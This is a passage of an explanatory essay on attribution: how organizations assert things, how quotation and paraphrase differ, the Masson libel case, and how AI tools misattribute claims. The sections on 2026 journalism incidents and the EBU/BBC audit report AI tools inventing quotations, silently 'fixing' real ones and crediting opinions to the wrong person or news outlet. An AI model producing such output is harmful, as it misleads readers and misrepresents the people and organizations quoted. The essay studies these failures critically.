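The accounts disagree most about the press officer. Lackey separates bad spokespersons from rogue ones. A bad spokesperson uses her authority to speak for the organization but gets the message wrong, perhaps because she wasn't listening at the board meeting. The organization has still made the assertion and must retract it. A rogue spokesperson speaks outside her subject, or for her own purposes, such as exposing the company, and the organization can deny having said anything. Two spokespersons could say the same sentence at the same press conference and only one of them would be speaking for the company, but a reporter couldn't tell which, because the difference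 depends on their motives. Ludwig would let the organization disown even an honest mistake if it clearly contradicted the spokesperson's instructions.

Lackey's view seems fairer to the audience. A shipping company that changed its schedules because of the press officer's answer has a reasonable complaint against the agency, which chose her to speak for it. But a report doesn't have to settle this, because "The agency's press officer said that the limit would fall next month, and the agency later said that she was wrong" is accurate either way.

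The deputy director's memo to her boss was only a recommendation. If the director sends all staff a memo on the agency's behalf saying that the limit is too high, the agency has told its staff so. "The agency says that the limit is too high" would still be a poor summary, because the agency is telling the public the opposite. Readers learn of this contradiction, which is the most newsworthy part, only if the summary includes both statements, as in "The agency told its staff in a memo, since leaked, that the limit is too high, although its public position is that the limit is safe."

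By Lackey's conditions, the committee's decision is not a coordinated assertion, because the three dissenters don't intend to convey it. It can still be an authority-based one if the committee's rules allow the chair or the majority to speak for it. Ludwig reaches the same result because everyone who takes part in the vote accepts the procedure and so commits to abide by the outcome. "The committee concluded that the limit is safe" is therefore correct, but "the committee's members think that the limit is safe" is false. A report that mentions the dissent should attribute it to the three members.

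Nobody treats an organization's silence as a statement in itself, but there is disagreement about how it affects someone else's statement. Suppose the board member's remark appears on Monday and the agency has not reacted by Friday. Ludwig's presumption of endorsement applies to people who already speak for the organization, so it doesn't obviously cover her. For Lackey, the remark remains the board member's own, although months of unchallenged remarks might make her a spokesperson. Lackey also rejects the idea that an organization's later objections decide whether it made a statement, because a company could then escape responsibility for something it had plainly said. For Paterson, the remark would be the agency's only if the agency accepted responsibility for it, and ignoring a journalist's email hardly does that. An AI system can safely report that the agency has not commented, but writing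 that the agency "did not deny it" suggests an endorsement that may not exist.

### Saying something false and lying

An organization can say something false without lying. According to the definition in Lackey's later book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, which Ball quotes in *Critical Notice*, a group lies when it states something it believes is false and intends to deceive its audience about it. A group believes something when a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons fit together. Operative members are roughly those whose positions in the group give them influence. By that standard, the chess club doesn't believe its announcement about the library, although Ludwig considers the announcement sincere.

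Hyska (2023) argues in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that Lackey's definitions leave a loophole. In Hyska's example, a reporter asks a drug company's spokeswoman whether its opioid pill is safe when someone crushes the coating. She has authority to speak on the subject but doesn't know the answer, so she makes her best guess and says yes. Nearly all the board members know from confidential tests that it isn't safe, but they hear of her statement only afterwards. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it disbelieves. Whether it lied depends on whether it intended to deceive, and no board member intended anything by a statement they didn't know about. A scheming executive could therefore keep spokespersons ignorant so that the company could mislead the public without lying.

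Lackey could close the loophole by saying that a group can have an intention that few or none of its members share, but this would conflict with her explanation of why groups can assert what no member asserts. She argued that people can authorize others to speak for them, whereas nobody can believe something on another person's behalf. Hyska observes that nobody can *intend* on another's behalf either, so Lackey must either give up her explanation or accept that the company in the example did not lie. This is a serious problem for a theory she designed to stop organizations from evading blame.

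Ball objects to the definition for a different reason. He thinks lying means intentionally asserting something false, so a company that tries to deceive people but happens to state the truth has been dishonest without lying. He also doubts that coordinated and authority-based assertions are different kinds of assertion rather than different ways of producing one.

None of these objections affects the sentence "The company said that the pill is safe when crushed." Hyska and Lackey agree that the company said this. "The company lied" requires evidence about what the board knew and intended, and a decision about which definition of lying to use. An AI system that has the press conference and the leaked test results can report both and say that they conflict.

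### Representatives whom nobody appointed

People sometimes treat someone as speaking for a group that never chose her. In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls such a person an informal political representative. In her view, the audience makes someone a representative by treating her as one. Some take the role willingly, others have it forced on them, and a few don't know they have it.

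Suppose a ferry captain complains about the speed limit on local radio. Journalists find her articulate and phone her whenever the harbour is in the news, and after a year their stories call her "the voice of the harbour's sailors". The sailors have no association and never held a vote, and many have never heard of her. If someone asks a chatbot what the harbour's sailors think, it may find a dozen stories that all quote her and answer that "sailors say the limit is too low".

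Mary's fellow protesters could hear what she was telling the media and could have objected. The sailors had no such chance, so their silence can hardly count as giving the captain authority. On Ludwig's account, a spokesperson needs the group's authorization as well as the audience's acceptance. Salkin's point is compatible with this, because someone can have a representative's influence without being able to commit anyone to a position. If the harbour agency consults the captain instead of the other sailors, her opinion affects them all. Reporters and AI systems are also part of the audience, and they add to her influence each time they present her as the sailors' voice. They could instead call her "a ferry captain who often speaks to the media about the harbour", which doesn't imply that she represents anyone.

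### Whom a law firm speaks for

People who compile data about public debate have to make these decisions in bulk. When US federal agencies propose a rule, they invite comments from anyone. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million of these comments and used some of them to test whose side language models take when they comment on proposed rules. To do this, they had to decide whom each commenter represented.

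The researchers used a language model to sort commenters into seven types, such as industry, labour unions and law firms, based on the comment and any affiliation it mentioned. In a second pass, they recorded on whose behalf each commenter was writing. When they compared the models' positions with those of different interests, they counted a law firm's comment as its client's and a trade association's comment as its members'. After they merged near-identical comments, the test material contained 60 from law firms. All 60 were written on behalf of clients, 54 of them from industry. Without the rule, these comments would have appeared as the opinions of lawyers.

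Elsewhere in the same study, Spangher and colleagues keep law firms separate. They found that law firms' comments mostly raise legal concerns (67%), whereas industry comments mostly raise economic ones (63%). Using both methods is reasonable, because the law firm (Goffman's "author") chooses the arguments and the client (his "principal") takes the position.

Treating a law firm's comment as its client's fits all three accounts of group assertion, because the client hires the firm, authorizes it to comment and has to answer for the result. Trade associations are harder to treat this way, because an association has its own board and official positions, and a member company may have voted against the comment or never seen it. The researchers were measuring which interests the comments serve, and their rule makes sense for that purpose. It would not justify a news report that a member, say a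 ferry company, "told the government" what the association wrote. The report should name the association, and could add that the ferry company belongs to it.

The classification also depends on what commenters say about themselves, since the researchers did not check identities against outside sources. They could not place about 10% of comments in any of the seven types. When one researcher checked ten of the labels by hand, eight were right and two were impossible to judge, including one for a comment that said only "please see the attached file".

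### A test before writing "the organization says"

The test in *Lindke v. Freed* asks whether an official had authority and claimed to be using it. A reporter needs a few more questions, which an AI system can also apply to the passages it has retrieved:

1. Does the speaker or document present the claim as the organization's position, and not as a personal view or a recommendation?
2. Does it come from someone with authority on this subject, or from a procedure such as a board vote? A press release or an official website is normally enough, but a senior job title is not.
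3. Did the organization address it to the public? If not, the report should say whom it told.
4. Is the claim the gist of the position? If it is only the spokesperson's choice of words, the report should credit the words to her.
5. Does the statement still stand, or has the organization corrected, disowned or replaced it?

If the answers are all favourable, "the organization says" is correct on every account above. If an answer is unknown, or the accounts disagree about it, the report can instead attribute the statement to the person and give her job: "A press officer for the agency said that the limit will fall next month." That sentence is true whether or not the agency has also said so.

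## Quotation and paraphrase: what a report may change

After identifying the speaker, as in "the agency's press officer said", a writer can quote her words, paraphrase them, or do some of each. A paraphrase can be accurate even if it shares no words with the original, but one changed word can make a quotation inaccurate. AI tools produce both forms fluently, and in 2026 a newspaper, a former media executive and a writer whose book was about truth all had to admit publishing AI-generated sentences as other people's words.

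### Four forms of reported speech

Suppose the harbour agency's deputy director says, "The limit is too high." A writer can report this in four ways:

| Form | Example | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | The deputy director said, "The limit is too high." | She produced those words |
| Indirect report | The deputy director said that the limit lets ships go too fast. | She said the same thing, in whatever words |
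| Mixed quotation | The deputy director said that the speed limit for ships is "too high". | She said the same thing, and the words in quotation marks are hers |
| Free indirect speech | The deputy director shook her head. The limit was too high, and nobody would listen. | She said or thought this, although the sentence has no "she said" |

Newspapers often use mixed quotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) takes an example from a New York Times story about a badly drafted law, under which offenders should receive a fine or a prison sentence "and both". The newspaper reported that an appeals court said this language "makes no sense", which gives readers both the court's opinion and three of its exact words.

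The philosophers Cappelen and Lepore, in *Varieties of Quotation*, show that a mixed quotation does two jobs at once. Their example is a report that Alice said that life "is difficult to understand". You could contradict it with an indirect report ("No, she said that death is difficult to understand") or with a direct quotation ("No, she said, 'Life is not difficult to understand'"), so it must have something in common with both. With the labels spelled out, their truth condition for the report is:

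∃u [Said(Alice, u) ∧ SameClaim(u, S) ∧ SameWords(u, Q)]

Here S is the whole sentence about life, and Q is the part of it in quotation marks. The formula means that Alice made some utterance u, that u expresses the same claim as S, and that u contains the words in Q. It describes an indirect report if we remove the SameWords condition, and a direct quotation if we instead remove the SameClaim condition and put all of S in quotation marks.

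Mixed quotation is especially useful when the reporter doesn't understand a word or doesn't want to adopt it. In another of Cappelen and Lepore's examples, Nicola says that Alice is a "philtosopher". A reporter can repeat this with "philtosopher" in quotation marks, without knowing whether Nicola made a mistake or used a word the reporter hasn't learned. An AI system can likewise quote an unfamiliar technical term from a document, which is safer than guessing at a synonym.

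Free indirect speech, which is common in novels, gives a character's opinion in the narrator's tense and pronouns, and readers work out whose opinion it is from the surrounding sentences. An AI summary can lose the attribution by dropping those sentences. Suppose a source describes the deputy director shaking her head and then continues, "The limit was too high." If the summary keeps only the second sentence, it reads as the source's own statement about the harbour, and attribution loss has occurred even though the wording is unchanged. An AI answer should add "she said", but only if the source makes clear that she said it and didn't just seem to think it.

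### When two people say the same thing

Galileo spoke Italian, so he may never have uttered any of the words in "the earth moves". "Galileo said that the earth moves" is true all the same. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1968), in *On saying that*, explained this by treating the report as two sentences:

Galileo said that. The earth moves.

The word "that" points to the second sentence. The reporter utters that sentence without vouching for it, and the report is true if Galileo once said the same thing. Davidson calls this relation between the two utterances "samesaying". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), two utterances samesay each other if they agree in "content, import or purport".

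The theory explains why a reporter can't freely replace one name with another for the same thing. Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it doesn't follow that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves. On Davidson's account, a reporter who makes that substitution is pointing to a different utterance, and Galileo may not have said the same thing as that utterance.

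Davidson's account has never won general acceptance. One objection, from Biro (2021) in *What Galileo Said*, is that a correct report has to adjust the speaker's tense, and Davidson's separate second sentence can't accommodate this. Tense does matter in practice. Suppose the deputy director criticizes the limit in May and the agency lowers it in July. If an AI system writes in December that she "said that the limit is too high", it presents her as a critic of the new limit, which she may support. "Said in May that the limit was too high" avoids this.

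Davidson also leaves samesaying rather loose, and Cappelen and Lepore think he is right to. In their view, which utterances say the same thing depends on how people actually report each other, and nothing settles it in advance. In *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning* (1997), they argue against the assumption that "A said that p" is true only if p is what A's sentence means. People often accept reports that depart from the meaning of the original sentence, and whether they do depends on the situation.

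A captain might ask a colleague on the quay whether the deputy director wants ships to slow down. If all she said was that the speed limit is too high, "Yes, she said they should slow down" would still be a good answer. At an official inquiry into whether she had recommended a lower limit, a lawyer would object to the same answer, because she gave an opinion and recommended nothing. *Speech act pluralism, minimal content and pragmemes* (Seymour, 2010) reports that by 2005 Cappelen and Lepore had come to hold that one utterance can assert a very large number of things, depending on the context.

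*What is meant by 'what is said'?*, a reply to their earlier paper, defends a closer connection between reports and meaning. It recommends understanding "saying" roughly as the philosopher Paul Grice did, who separated what a speaker says from what she only implies. In this stricter sense, the deputy director said that the limit is too high and at most implied that ships should slow down.

Cappelen and Lepore seem right about how people use the word "said". But an AI system usually can't tell whether its user is on the quay or at the inquiry, and a user who asks out of curiosity may later paste the answer into a complaint. The stricter sense is therefore the better rule for AI answers. Letting practice decide the matter is also uncomfortable when AI systems do more and more of the reporting. If they were habitually careless and readers got used to it, careless reports might start to count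 as correct.

A strict rule still lets a system summarize. If the deputy director says that the limit is too high and that the harbour needs more patrol boats, the system can report one claim and leave out the other, as long as it keeps any condition attached to the claim it reports. If she said that the limit is too high *in fog*, "She said that the limit is too high" attributes a much broader claim to her.

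### Descriptions that the speaker would reject

Suppose an astronomer of Galileo's time, who believed that the sun goes round the earth, said, "The earth stands still," and somebody reported, "He said that the third planet from the sun stands still." The astronomer was talking about the third planet from the sun, but he would have been indignant at that description because it makes him sound as if he had contradicted himself.

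Philosophers separate two readings of a sentence like "He said that the third planet from the sun stands still." On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), he said of a certain planet, which is the third from the sun, that it stands still, and the report is true. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the description is part of what he said, and the report is false. English uses the same sentence for both, so the reader has to guess whether the description is the speaker's or the reporter's.

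In politics, people often argue over what to call something. Suppose the deputy director says, "The new mooring fee is fair," and the boat owners who have to pay it call it the "boat tax". An AI system retrieves her remark along with four angry articles by boat owners, and writes, "The deputy director said that the boat tax is fair." On the *de re* reading this is true. But most readers will conclude that she admits the fee is a tax, which she may deny.

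Quotation marks around the phrase would make matters worse. In "She said that the 'boat tax' is fair", the writer might intend them to show distance from the phrase, but readers may think "boat tax" was her expression. Cappelen and Lepore discuss a similar ambiguity in "Alice said that 'Butcher Bob' is ugly", which could be about a man or about his nickname. A better report would keep her term and put the nickname where it can't be mistaken for hers: "She said that the new mooring fee, which boat owners call a tax, is fair."

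Reporters sometimes have to substitute their own descriptions for a speaker's words. If the deputy director says, "He's wrong about that," a reporter has to explain who "he" is and what he is wrong about for the report to be useful. This is harmless if she would recognize and accept the description, but not if it relies on something the reporter knows and she didn't. Suppose she says that whoever steered a ferry into the pier was careless, and it later turns out that it was the mayor. Reporting that "the deputy director called the mayor careless" would be misleading at best, since she had nobody in particular in mind.

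### Exact words or a demonstration

Replacing a word inside quotation marks can make a sentence false, even if the replacement is a perfect synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "'Bachelor' has eight letters", which becomes false if you replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". Likewise, a writer who quotes the deputy director as saying "The limit is excessive" has misquoted her if she used a different word, even one that means the same as "excessive".

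On the strict view of quotation, the words between the marks have to be the speaker's own. But a printed quotation can't reproduce everything about a spoken remark. Davidson suggested that a quotation picks out a shape. Cappelen and Lepore point out that speech is a difficulty for this view, because a spoken sentence is made of sounds and has no shape in common with the printed one. They require only that the spoken and printed sentences count as the same words, and they leave open what makes them the same.

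In "Quotations as Demonstrations" (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued that someone who quotes is demonstrating what another person did, and that demonstrations are selective. If you drag one foot to show a friend how your uncle limps, your friend understands that you are imitating his walk and not his shoes. Similarly, someone who says, "And she was like, 'Oh great, another meeting,'" may be demonstrating a colleague's sarcasm and not her exact words, and listeners understand this.

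Clark and Gerrig's account fits conversation better than the strict view does. It also explains quotations in translation, which preserve a speaker's content and perhaps her tone but none of her words. But it doesn't justify loose quotation by newspapers or AI systems. Print can't show a sneer or an accent, so wording is nearly the only feature of a remark that a printed quotation can demonstrate. Readers of a news story take the quoted words to be the speaker's, and readers of an AI answer with links to its sources have good reason to do the same.

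### How much of a quotation can change before it is false

The U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in libel law on changes to quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives soon after he presented his own theories about Freud in a lecture. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length and quoted him extensively in *The New Yorker*. Masson sued over six passages, saying that Malcolm had made up five and left out a crucial part of the other. None of the six appeared as published in the more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said that she had also taken notes of conversations she didn't record.

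The Court was deciding only whether the case could go to a jury, so it assumed that Masson was telling the truth wherever the tapes didn't show otherwise. As a public figure, he had to prove that Malcolm published something knowing it was false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was. The Court therefore had to decide what makes an inexact quotation false.

Masson proposed that any deliberate change is a falsehood, except to correct grammar or syntax. The Supreme Court thought this too strict. Interviewers who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, and even with a recording, somebody has to add punctuation and tidy up rambling speech. The lower court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. The Supreme Court rejected this too. It had allowed such freedom to writers who described an ambiguous source in their own words, but readers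 who see quotation marks assume that the writer isn't interpreting. The Court held instead that a deliberately altered quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration materially changes the meaning.

It then applied the test to the six passages:

| What Malcolm published | What was on the tapes | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior analysts treated Masson like "an intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
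| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He called its library "priceless", and elsewhere talked of having great parties there | Yes, but this was a closer question |
| He took a new middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He said of an insulting line in his lecture, "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because "it was true" | Yes |
| He predicted that analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He said that "analysis stands or falls with me now" | Yes |
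| Asked to keep silent because it was honorable, he replied that the analyst asking "had the wrong man" | He used those words, but the analyst had also told him that he would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

The "wrong man" passage is the most instructive for anyone who shortens documents. Masson did say those words, but the published version cut the less noble reasons he had been offered. This made him appear to refuse to do the honorable thing, when he had refused a bargain. The Court observed that an exact quotation out of context can distort a speaker's meaning.

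Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, disagreed with the test. He wrote that a writer who uses quotation marks asserts that the person spoke those words, so a writer who knows otherwise has published a knowing falsehood, even if the meaning is unchanged. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." White accepted that many misquotations are too trivial to be libel, but he thought courts should ask separately whether a quotation is false and whether it harms anyone. An author who can't remember the exact words can simply leave out the quotation marks.

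Malcolm eventually won. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, two trials followed the Supreme Court's decision, and the second jury found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that she had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

The majority's test is a sensible way to decide who should pay damages, since changing a word without changing the meaning rarely hurts anyone. It is less convincing as a definition of a false quotation, and the majority conceded that any alteration is false "in some sense". The sentence "Masson said, 'It sounded better'" is false if he used other words, even though the change did him little harm.

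White's position is also the better one for AI systems. The majority made allowances for fallible memories, hurried notes and the awkwardness of putting speech into print. A retrieval system that has the text in its prompt doesn't face these problems, and can copy the words or paraphrase them without quotation marks. Translation is the main exception, and there the system can label the quotation as a translation.

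### Quotations from AI tools

A language model produces quotations the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that the quoted words occur in a source. A model trained on thousands of political speeches can write a convincing quotation for any politician that looks no different from one it copied.

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times published an article that attributed an AI-fabricated quote to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative opposition. The quote was about members of Parliament who had switched parties. It began, "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," and said they should resign that night and fight a by-election the next day. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quote also ran in print, on page A7, and stayed on the website until the newspaper corrected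 it on 1 May.

In an editors' note, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied onto his blog, the newspaper described the remark as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the AI "rendered as a quotation". It also said the reporter should have checked the remark. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the newspaper had nothing to add when the magazine asked.

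Tobitt's (2026) running list of such incidents, *AI in journalism*, prints both the invented remark and the genuine one that replaced it. The genuine remark opens with "My personal opinion is" and says that when members break their word and switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". Poilievre was proposing a new power for voters, but in the AI version he demands that the members resign at once. He also presented the proposal as a personal opinion, while the AI version sounds like an opposition leader speaking for his party, so the AI tool changed his capacity as well as his words. Even a paraphrase that described the proposal accurately, such as "The Conservatives want voters to be able to remove such members", would get his capacity wrong unless the party had adopted the idea.

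The article dated the invented remark to a speech in March, but the genuine one comes from a speech in April, so it isn't the original that the AI tool garbled. Poilievre may also think that such members ought to resign, but the newspaper's sentence reported what he said in March, not his views in general. Only evidence about the March speech could have supported that sentence, with or without quotation marks.

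Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, wrote a blog about journalism. The journalist Menno van den Bos checked 53 of his posts and found that 15 contained quotations he couldn't verify. Vandermeersch admitted the problem, and Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship. Tobitt reports that Vandermeersch had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarize reports, and had then worked from the summaries. Vandermeersch said he had wrongly put words into people's mouths when he "should have presented them as paraphrases".

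One of the people he quoted didn't accept this. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she writes that he had credited her with a remark about "immersive knowledge" that she hadn't made on her podcast or, as far as she could tell, anywhere else. He had also attributed quotations from eight commentators to a special issue in which, by her account, none of their remarks appeared. She objects that these couldn't be paraphrases because there was no original to paraphrase.

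In May 2026, a week after Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* came out, the New York Times reported on its front page that the book, which is about how AI affects what people believe, contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 faulty quotations. They had stayed in the book through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it.

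Rosenbaum says that AI tools he was using to edit the book "fixed" some quotations. This is his own account of his own mistake, but it is plausible, because a model asked to polish a chapter may polish the quotations too. This error differs from the Swisher line, because a tool that improves a real quotation starts from something a person said. The 26 quotations that failed checking should not all be counted as inventions, because a quotation can also fail when somebody said it differently or when its source has vanished.

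### Telling an invention from a paraphrase in quotation marks

A simple way to tell these errors apart is to remove the quotation marks and turn the sentence into an indirect report. If the report is true, the only mistake was presenting the writer's words as the speaker's. If it is false, the sentence misrepresents what the speaker said, and removing the quotation marks won't correct that.

Malcolm's "it sounded better" passes this test, since Masson did say that he took the name because he liked it. The Swisher quotation and the remark about immersive knowledge both fail. Vandermeersch says that his quotations reflected his interpretation of what people had said. That defence may be fair for some of them, but it can't be for the ones that had no source. The Poilievre quotation fails as a report of the March speech unless he said something equivalent there.

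Both errors can occur in the same article. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist over a story that contained fabricated and misquoted material. According to Tobitt, the journalist had wanted an AI tool to summarize experts' quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. The newspaper was right to delete seven paragraphs and correct two other quotations, since invented material has to be removed and a misquotation can be fixed by restoring the correct words.

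The cause at Berlingske also suggests a precaution for AI developers. A person asked to summarize a letter but given an empty envelope will normally say that there is no letter. A system should likewise check that it has a source before quoting from it, and report if the source is missing.

### What an automatic check can and can't catch

A computer can check a direct quotation more easily than almost any other statement in an AI answer, because the quotation should match the source word for word. The software searches the source for the quoted words and, if it can't find them, can prompt the model to copy the passage again or drop the quotation marks. The search should allow for differences in punctuation, and it won't work if the quotation has been translated. When Tobitt quotes Berlingske's editor-in-chief, she notes that Google translated his words, and an AI answer could include a similar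 note.

Such a search would have caught the Poilievre quotation if the software had had the text of the speech. Without the text, the failed search would still have been a warning. But removing the quotation marks after a failed search is safe only if somebody also checks the content. Otherwise the system will turn an invented quotation into an invented paraphrase, which is harder to detect because searching for exact words won't expose it.

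Checking that the quoted words appear in the source does not catch quotations that are exact but misleading. An answer that quotes Poilievre as saying "Constituents should be able to petition to throw them out" uses his exact words but omits "My personal opinion is", which came just before them. The reporting verb can also mislead, since "admitted" in place of "said" implies that the claim is true.

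Rosenbaum's article about his book contains another example. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The wording may well be exact, but the reply describes AI companies as building machines that "still manufacture plausible falsehoods", and a reader could take this for an admission by OpenAI. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone at the company wrote or approved it. Rosenbaum could have kept the same words and credited them to the chatbot alone by writing "ChatGPT, when asked about OpenAI's position, replied".

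## Claims assigned to the wrong person or organization

An AI answer can quote a remark exactly but credit it to the wrong person. When LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT about Ukraine's minerals deal in 2025, ChatGPT quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky as calling the deal "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then a minister in his government, had said it, and the article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed the quote to her.

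LRT was taking part in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. AI answers can misattribute a claim by naming the wrong person, naming an outlet instead of the person it quoted, attributing one member's view to a whole organization, describing the speaker misleadingly, or treating silence as a statement. No single check catches all of these errors. For example, software that searched the source for the quoted words would have passed the Zelensky answer.

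### How the audit worked

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 questions, which came from audiences' searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put each question, preceded by an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible," to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

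Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, direct quotations, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
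|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| With sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| With separating opinion from fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| With direct quotations, among the 1,053 answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |

None of these rows is a misattribution rate. The sourcing figure includes answers with no links and links to pages that don't support the claim. The quotation figure combines wrong words with wrong speakers. The opinion figure includes both misattributed opinions and opinions with no speaker attached. In one example of this attribution loss, Copilot told Czech Radio as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

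The counts allow a rough upper limit. Journalists found significant problems with opinions in 176 answers and with quotations in 128. If all those problems had been misattributions, and no answer had both, they would have affected 11% of answers. The true share of answers with seriously misattributed opinions or quotations that the journalists noticed must be lower. This limit leaves out factual claims credited to the wrong source and lesser problems, which were common. When lesser problems are included, 24% of answers had some problem with opinion and fact, and 40% of the answers with quotations had some problem with those quotations.

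### The wrong person

The Zelensky answer named the right country but the wrong person. If Svyrydenko was speaking for the government, "Ukraine's government called the deal balanced and fair" would have been correct. But a president's praise is bigger news than a minister's, and a reader who thinks the deal is bad would now hold Svyrydenko's words against Zelensky.

Other answers credited real people and organizations with claims that the cited pages didn't contain. Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, the news programme of the German broadcaster ARD, describes Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the Tagesschau page it cited doesn't. ChatGPT wrote that Janne Toivonen, an EU specialist at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, had described Orbán weakening the independence of Hungary's courts. Toivonen's article was about Orbán but didn't mention that.

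Mistakes like these are hard to notice because many other people have made the same criticisms of Orbán. A reader who checks whether the claim is reasonable will find that it is, and would have to open the article to learn that its author didn't make it. The broadcasters said that checking a single answer thoroughly could take hours.

An answer can also name the right organization but change its position. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited an SRF article. According to that article, the EU is reluctant to criticize Hungary. The EU may well have raised those concerns, but the article didn't support the claim.

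### The outlet instead of the person it quoted

News organizations often report opinions they don't hold. In many of the audit's examples, the AI system attributed an opinion to the news organization that had only reported it.

When asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Copilot replied that climate change had greatly increased the risk of fire there, "according to an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF. The finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. "According to ZDF" would have been ambiguous, because people use "according to" both for whoever makes a claim and for whoever passes it on. The word "analysis" wrongly implies that ZDF journalists did the research.

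Gemini wrote that, according to the news service of the Belgian broadcaster VRT, the AI revolution wouldn't even have taken place without Nvidia. That claim came from Tom Simonts, a financial economist, not from VRT. In another answer, Gemini referred to expert consensus from "the BBC News and other health authorities", wrongly counting the BBC as a health authority.

The most serious case involved the Swedish broadcaster SVT. Gemini's answer on whether Orbán is a dictator first said that SVT and others report widespread criticism of his government. A few paragraphs later, it counted SVT among the critics, writing that "critics, including SVT and other news sources," argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. By the end, it named SVT as one of the commentators pointing out that Orbán is dismantling liberal democracy, but the link beside that sentence led to the Center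 for American Progress, a US think tank. SVT called this "deeply troubling", which is understandable, because a public broadcaster has to be impartial and the answer made it appear to be taking a side against a foreign prime minister.

Such errors can also reduce an audience's trust in a news outlet. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

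Gemini also often named a source without linking to it. In 54% of its answers, journalists noted a phrase like "sources such as RTBF say", followed by a link to another organization or no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini gave "the key factors, according to CBC News" and linked to five pages, none of them from CBC. In its own coverage, CBC could find the statements only in interviews with experts.

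The 54% combines sourcing claims that were wrong with claims that nobody could check, some of which may have been true, so it is not the share of Gemini's answers that credited the wrong organization. The difference is small for readers, because a true attribution with no link looks the same to them as a false one.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a harder case involving news agencies, which sell their stories to other outlets. Perplexity gave the Myanmar death toll "according to RTBF", the French-language Belgian broadcaster, but the RTBF articles came almost entirely from agencies such as AFP, which RTBF credited in the bylines. The phrase isn't false, since RTBF published the articles and would presumably correct them if they were wrong, but it can mislead. If an answer cites three broadcasters for a death toll and all three took it from AFP, the reader will think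 that three newsrooms reached the figure independently.

Naming both the speaker and the outlet avoids most of these problems, and the assistants sometimes did this. Gemini wrote that the United States Geological Survey, "cited by RTVE" (the Spanish broadcaster), had estimated that the Myanmar earthquake could have killed more than 10,000 people. This correctly identifies who made the estimate and who reported it. RTVE objected to the claim itself, because Gemini left out the probability. The survey's model had given a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

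### One member's view given to the organization

An AI system that reported the deputy director's podcast remark as the harbour agency's position would be attributing one member's view to the whole organization. None of the audit's published examples is clearly an error of this kind, although the journalists may have come across some.

Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that, according to sources from Radio France, he allegedly had. It had taken this from "Charline Explodes the Facts", a comedy segment, and it repeated a lewd joke from the script. The segment did go out under Radio France's name, but its presenter was speaking as a comedian, not reporting news for the broadcaster. The journalist who rated the answer objected that it used Radio France's name without mentioning that the source was humorous.

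ARD made a related complaint that assistants cited its user forums, where audience members argue with each other, instead of its news articles. A link to a forum post carries the broadcaster's name, but the opinion belongs to whoever wrote the post, who may not work for ARD.

### A misleading description of the speaker

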